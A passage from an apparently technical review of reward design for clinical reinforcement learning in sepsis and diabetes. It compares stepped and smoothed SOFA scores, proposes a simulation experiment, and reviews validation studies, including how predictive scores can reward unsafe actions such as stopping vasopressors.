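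*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* uses a risk index instead of glucose bands to steer patients toward 112.5 mg/dL, not just keep them in range. Some recent designs combine the two. For example, *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) puts a smooth risk index inside a piecewise reward.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

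To measure the effect of smoothing, researchers would need to change only the shape of the score. *MedGym* could support such an experiment. Four programs would all receive the raw measurements and use the same algorithm and vasopressor penalty. Each would have a different score as its level reward: stepped, piecewise linear, sigmoid or deliberately misfitted.

Oxygen saturation suits the misfitted score better than bilirubin does because treatment can change saturation within hours. *MedGym*'s cut-offs are 94%, 90%, 85% and 80%. The straight lines in this example pass halfway up each step, as the sigmoids roughly do, so neither score has a general advantage. The misfitted score matches the straight lines except between 85% and 90%, where it dips to −0.5 at 87%.

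| Score | At 87% saturation | At 89% saturation | Gain from the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Straight lines | 2.10 | 1.70 | +0.40 |
| Sigmoids of width 1 | 2.07 | 1.74 | +0.33 |
| Misfitted | −0.50 | 0.83 | −1.33 |

A healthy saturation scores about zero, so the misfitted program should steer patients toward a saturation of about 87%. If it doesn't, the experiment probably can't detect the subtler effect of smoothing. Comparing the stepped and straight-line programs would show whether slopes between cut-offs help, and adding the sigmoid program to the comparison would show whether the type of curve matters.

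The outcome must not come from any of the four scores. Time with lactate below 4 mmol/L would work if the algorithm has no lactate penalty, as with SAC. Low saturation raises lactate in the simulator's equations, so this outcome should also reveal the harm from the misfitted score. But the equations make lactate respond gradually to saturation, which may favor the smooth scores. If real patients deteriorated abruptly below some threshold, the stepped score might do better than in the simulation.

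Researchers would need to train each program several times, and should test every trained version on the same simulated patients from the same starting states. If the difference in safe time between two programs had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across patients, 70 patients would give a margin of error of about 2.3 points. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs. As with hospital records, researchers should also count how often the programs choose different doses.

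A second version could use the UVA/Padova simulator, because the effect of insulin on glucose is much better understood than drug effects in sepsis. It could reuse the split from *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, which divides 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children in each group. The researchers would have to decide whether to calculate the reward from true glucose or from sensor readings. *Reinforcement Learning*, an article on managing blood glucose, used noisy sensor readings when testing several rewards, including continuous ones. Running the experiment both ways would show how much of any benefit from smoothing comes from reducing noise at the cut-offs.

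In the diabetes version, the rewards and the usual outcomes all depend on glucose, a weakness the sepsis version avoids. Time in range is a stepped score and average risk is a smooth one, so each favors programs trained on a similar reward. Reporting both, along with the time spent below 54 mg/dL, would make that bias visible but not remove it.

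## Clinical studies of whether finer scores track outcomes

A smoothed score changes whenever a measurement does, but those changes may not track how ill the patient is. Clinical researchers have tested SOFA, its 2025 revision and several scores learned from hospital records against patients' outcomes, but they do not seem to have tested cxSOFA or the sigmoid SOFA. The existing results are still relevant to smoothed scores because a curve drawn through SOFA's cut-offs keeps SOFA's assumption that a point is equally bad in every organ and at every level.

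### Points in different organs

*Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* (Pölkki, Pekkarinen and colleagues, 2022) examined the first-day scores of 63,756 patients in 26 Finnish intensive care units. It counted an organ as failing if it scored 3 or 4 points. *Validity of the total SOFA score in patients ≥ 80 years old* used the same definition for 3,882 patients in 22 countries. The Finnish study's odds ratios are for death in the hospital, while the 22-country study's are for death in intensive care. An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of dying were five times as high with the organ failure as without it.

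| Failing organ system | Hospital mortality, Finland | Adjusted odds ratio, Finland | Adjusted odds ratio, aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 14.9% | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| Respiratory | 22.5% | 2.41 | 1.53 |
| Nervous system | 26.9% | 5.00 | 2.79 |
| Kidneys | 34.6% | 4.93 | 1.87 |
| Coagulation | 34.8% | 4.04 | 2.72 |
| Liver | 40.1% | 4.24 | 1.74 |

A SOFA point does not carry the same risk of death in every organ system. If SOFA's weights followed the logarithms of the Finnish odds ratios, nervous system failure would count about 3.6 times as much as cardiovascular failure. Among Finnish patients with a total SOFA score below 9, those with cardiovascular failure were no more likely to die than those with no organ failure. Pölkki and colleagues suggest that the cardiovascular score has become inflated because doctors now start norepinephrine earlier and more often than they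 did in the 1990s.

Smoothing does not change these weights. A program trained on cxSOFA gets about the same reward for lowering the circulation score from 3 to 2 as for lowering the nervous system score from 3 to 2. The sigmoid SOFA of Wang and colleagues is further from the Finnish results, since it gives up to 4 points for the vasopressor dose and at most 2 for the kidneys.

Copying the Finnish weights into a reward would still be a mistake, because the right weights seem to depend on who the patients are. In the older patients, kidney failure was hardly worse than cardiovascular failure, and the liver estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The right weights may also change during a stay, which *Analyzing how the components of the SOFA score change over time* investigates. According to its introduction, earlier studies looked at one center and one point in time, and some of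 them found the coma score to be the most important predictor.

### Points at different levels

The steps within a single organ's score are also uneven. In Finland, patients with 1 point for coagulation died about as often as patients with none, and the same was true for the lungs. For both, mortality rose with each further point. For the circulation, it rose clearly only at 4 points.

This counts against the usual argument for smoothing. A rise in platelets from 102 to 149 leaves the SOFA score unchanged and improves cxSOFA by 0.94 points, but mortality in that range differs little from mortality among patients with normal counts. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* (Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to choose new cut-offs from the deaths of American patients. The algorithm placed the first platelet cut-off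 at 83.5, so counts of 99, 102 and 149 all score zero. Because it penalizes extra bands, it could have missed a gradual change in mortality. A rise from 102 to 149 in one patient may also be a good sign, even if patients who start at those two counts have similar prospects.

*Non-linear and Interaction Analyses of Biomarkers for Organ Dysfunctions as Predictive Markers* found that the odds of death rose steadily with each coagulation and nervous-system point, but were lower at 4 liver points than at 1 to 3. The odds ratio for the kidneys was also lower at 4 points. One possible reason is that SOFA, as Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues point out, can't distinguish long-standing kidney disease from a new failure. A smooth curve fitted to the kidney odds would turn down at the top, and a program trained on it would earn reward when a very high creatinine rose further. Fitting to outcomes can therefore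 create the same kind of backward slope as a badly fitted polynomial.

A one-point rise in the SOFA-2 total also goes with a much larger increase in mortality at high scores than at low ones. Calculated from the counts that Ranzani and colleagues give for 337,972 patients, mortality in intensive care was 2.1% at a total of 1 and 2.3% at 2, compared with 39.1% at 12 and 45.9% at 13. The increase from 12 to 13 is about 34 times the increase from 1 to 2, but a difference reward is the same size for both. Replacing each organ's steps with a curve doesn't fix this, because the designer still adds the organ scores in the same way.

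### How much information bands lose

Statisticians have long objected to cutting measurements into categories. In 1957 David Cox calculated how much of the variation in a normally distributed measurement remains when it is divided into groups at the best possible cut-offs and each value is replaced by its group's average.

| Number of groups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation kept | 64% | 81% | 88% | 92% | 94% |

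SOFA has five bands per organ, so it could lose as little as 8% of the variation. But its cut-offs serve a purpose other than preserving variation, and most patients have a normal reading for most organs. If the bands held 70%, 15%, 10%, 4% and 1% of patients, they would keep only about 65% of the variation. Nearly all of the loss would be among the 70% in the healthiest band. A smoothed score with a floor at zero for healthy patients would not recover that loss, and recovering it would not be useful.

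These figures concern differences between patients, while a reward depends on changes in one patient, which are usually smaller. Suppose platelet counts are spread evenly across bands 50 units wide and each count then moves up or down by 5. One change in ten crosses a cut-off. The squared correlation between the change in points and the real change is then 0.1, so the stepped score captures about 10% of the variation. For moves of 25 units it captures half. The general rule, for moves smaller than a band, is

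share captured = size of the change / width of the band

Bands that lose 8% of the information for comparing patients can therefore lose 90% of the information for tracking changes in one patient. However, a 5-unit change is within laboratory error, so most of what a smooth score would add at that scale is noise. The case for smoothing is strongest when a change is larger than the measurement error but smaller than a band.

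Categories are usually defended as practical because a doctor can add up points at the bedside and see which organ produced them. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues describe the opacity of more flexible models as a major barrier to their use. A computer can easily calculate a reward from a curve, so ease of calculation matters little here, but being able to check the score is still important.

### Stepped and continuous scores compared

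Most studies judge a score by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Besides the SOFA-2 study and the recalibration, two recent studies used patients with sepsis. Pei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, calculated both versions of SOFA for patients in a Chinese drug trial. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis*, built an hourly index from the records of three American health systems. They measured the AUROC only among pairs of patients with the same SOFA-2 total, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from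 the other studies.

| Score | Form | Patients tested | AUROC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA-2, general intensive care | Stepped, with new cut-offs | 1,002,956 | 0.79 | SOFA: 0.77 |
| SOFA-2, sepsis trial | Stepped, with new cut-offs | 1,089 | 0.646 | SOFA: 0.641 |
| Recalibrated SOFA-derived score | Stepped, with learned cut-offs and weights | 14,848 | 0.811 | Simplified SOFA: 0.751 |
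| Hourly sepsis index | Continuous | 22,588 | 0.71–0.79, same SOFA-2 total only | Other tools: at most 0.65 |

Only the last of these is a continuous score. Moving SOFA's cut-offs made little difference in either a million general patients or the trial. Pei and colleagues also added up to five immune markers to SOFA-2 in a flexible machine-learning model, and none of the 31 marker combinations significantly changed the AUROC. The trial had only about 100 deaths in intensive care, which is few for such a model to learn from.

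They add that prediction is a questionable test for SOFA, since its developers meant it to measure organ dysfunction. The SOFA-2 team partly shared this view, and its rules prioritized clinical meaning over predictive accuracy when the data conflicted with the expert panel. An almost unchanged AUROC therefore does not mean the revision failed.

The recalibration shows how much a stepped score can improve without smoothing. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues used decision trees to choose between two and five bands for each measurement, then searched for the whole-number weights that best predicted death. Except for blood pressure, they required that points never fall as a measurement got worse. The resulting score runs from 0 to 71. With the same inputs, an unrestricted model called XGBoost reached 0.818, only 0.007 more than the recalibrated score. Logistic regression, which in its plain form draws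 a straight line for each measurement, reached 0.775, so well-placed steps predicted death better than straight lines did.

The gain of 0.06 over SOFA may be overstated. The comparison score left out drug doses and urine output, which the database did not record reliably. The team also excluded 90% of patients because at least one measurement was missing. Allowing one missing value expanded the group from 14,848 to 61,469 patients and reduced the typical gain to 0.037.

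They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times on different samples of patients. The coma-scale cut-off hardly moved, but those for platelets, bilirubin and oxygen varied more. The ranking of patients stayed much the same. The variation in cut-offs is a modest argument for smoothing, because a sharp jump implies that researchers know more precisely than they do where the danger begins. Averaging the 1,000 scores would turn the less certain steps into slopes.

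### What the continuous index adds

Continuous scores of this kind go back at least to 2019, when Shickel and colleagues published *DeepSOFA*. Zhu and colleagues use simpler networks and more measurements, training 20 small neural networks on 43 routinely recorded variables. They labeled every hour of a patient's record with the same outcome, whether the patient eventually died in the hospital or left for hospice care. Their index is the average of the networks' standardized outputs.

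Their test comes close to checking whether patients with equal scores are equally ill, and it indicates that they are not. At 24 hours, the index ranked the patient with the worse outcome higher in 71% to 79% of tied pairs, depending on the hospital system. Tools including the change in SOFA-2 since the first hour did so in at most 65%.

This doesn't show that smoothing SOFA would separate the same patients, because the index includes age and many measurements that SOFA leaves out, and the networks can combine them in ways that a sum of six curves can't. A fair test would break ties with a smoothed SOFA-2 that uses the same measurements as the stepped version.

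The tied pairs also show why the ordinary AUROC is a poor way to detect the benefit of a finer score. If a finer score only breaks ties,

gain in AUROC = share of pairs that are tied × (AUROC among tied pairs − 0.5)

Of the held-out MIMIC-IV patients, 1,160 died or went to hospice and 9,189 did not, which gives about 10.7 million pairs with one patient from each group. In about 0.91 million of these pairs (8.5%), both patients had the same SOFA-2 total. Breaking every tie correctly would raise the AUROC by only 0.04. A smoothed SOFA could gain more than that, because it can also reorder patients whose totals differ, but a score could follow patients much more closely and still barely raise the AUROC.

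### Why a good predictor can be a bad reward

A predictive score can use anything correlated with death, whether or not changing it would help the patient. In the data that Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues used, 33.7% of patients who received norepinephrine died in intensive care, compared with 10.4% of those who did not, and their score accordingly gives 6 points for the drug. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose circulation is failing, so withholding it would not lower a patient's risk to 10.4%.

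A program rewarded for lowering the score could still earn those 6 points by stopping the drug. In this example, a patient's mean arterial pressure is 60 mmHg on 0.05 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and falls to 48 mmHg when the program stops the drug.

| Score | Before | After | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| SOFA-2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Recalibrated score (0 to 71) | 6 | 4 | +2 |
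| cxSOFA, as presumably intended | 3.5 | 4.4 | −0.9 |

Three of the four scores reward a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Only cxSOFA penalizes it, because its blood pressure line is much steeper than SOFA's. The recalibrated score would also penalize the fall if the pressure dropped to about 40 mmHg, where it adds 11 points. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues do not propose their score as a reward, and they warn that the drug weights describe prognosis only in their patients. Low pressure could still harm other organs and cancel the gain later, but the immediate reward under those three scores favors letting the pressure fall.

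Treatment can also improve a measurement without improving the organ. Yu and colleagues note that a platelet transfusion raises the count directly, and SOFA doesn't adjust for this. If a transfusion raises the count from 60 to 80, SOFA doesn't change, but cxSOFA gives a reward of about 0.41 points. In a study of heparin, that reward would be credited to whatever heparin dose the patient was getting at the time. One proposed remedy is to keep using the lowest count from before the transfusion. Dialysis likewise lowers creatinine while the kidneys are still failing, so SOFA-2 gives every dialysis patient 4 kidney points.

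The tests in a patient's record also reflect how worried the doctors were. In the recalibration study, mortality was 17% among patients with a complete set of measurements and 4.5% among the rest, largely because doctors order more tests for sicker patients. When Zhu and colleagues tested lactate as a predictor, they ranked every patient without a lactate result as lower risk than every patient with one. This is sensible for prediction, but as a reward it would favor a program that ordered fewer tests, or one whose patients happened to have fewer.

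Even the outcome can depend on decisions as well as illness. Hospice discharges made up 9.3% of patients at Emory Healthcare, one of the three systems in the study, but 1.6% of the MIMIC-IV validation group. A network trained to predict death or hospice care learns, in part, to predict whether doctors and families will decide to stop treating a patient.

Some of the best predictors are useless in a reward. Age helps to predict who will die, but it doesn't change during a stay, so as a separate term it cancels out of a difference reward. A predictor can also stay constant through changes that matter to the patient. The recalibrated score gives 9 points for a coma-scale reading of 4.5 or lower and none above that. When a patient wakes from a coma and the reading rises from 5 to 15, the recalibrated score doesn't change, while SOFA falls by 4 points. The recalibrated score also has no cut-offs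 for creatinine above 1.665 mg/dL, so a fall from 4.5 to 1.8 doesn't change it, but lowers SOFA by 2 points.

*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (2015) points out more generally that scores trained on outcomes do not carry over well when doctors change how they treat patients, and a new treatment policy is such a change. The paper proposes instead that experts say which of two moments was worse. An algorithm then learns a score that agrees with these rankings and changes smoothly from one period to the next. This smoothness over time is separate from whether the score moves in steps as a measurement changes.

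The 2015 study also checked whether its scores rose before septic shock and how they changed before and after patients received a rapid dose of fluid for low blood pressure. These tests are better suited to evaluating a reward than an AUROC is. The fluid results need some care to interpret, because patients may improve or worsen around that time for other reasons.

Randomized trials would avoid that difficulty. Researchers could calculate stepped and smoothed SOFA daily in both arms of many trials, then see which score's differences between arms better matched the differences in deaths. De Grooth and colleagues compared trials this way using the original SOFA. Pei and colleagues also used data from a randomized trial, but they calculated the scores only at the start, before the drug could have had any effect.
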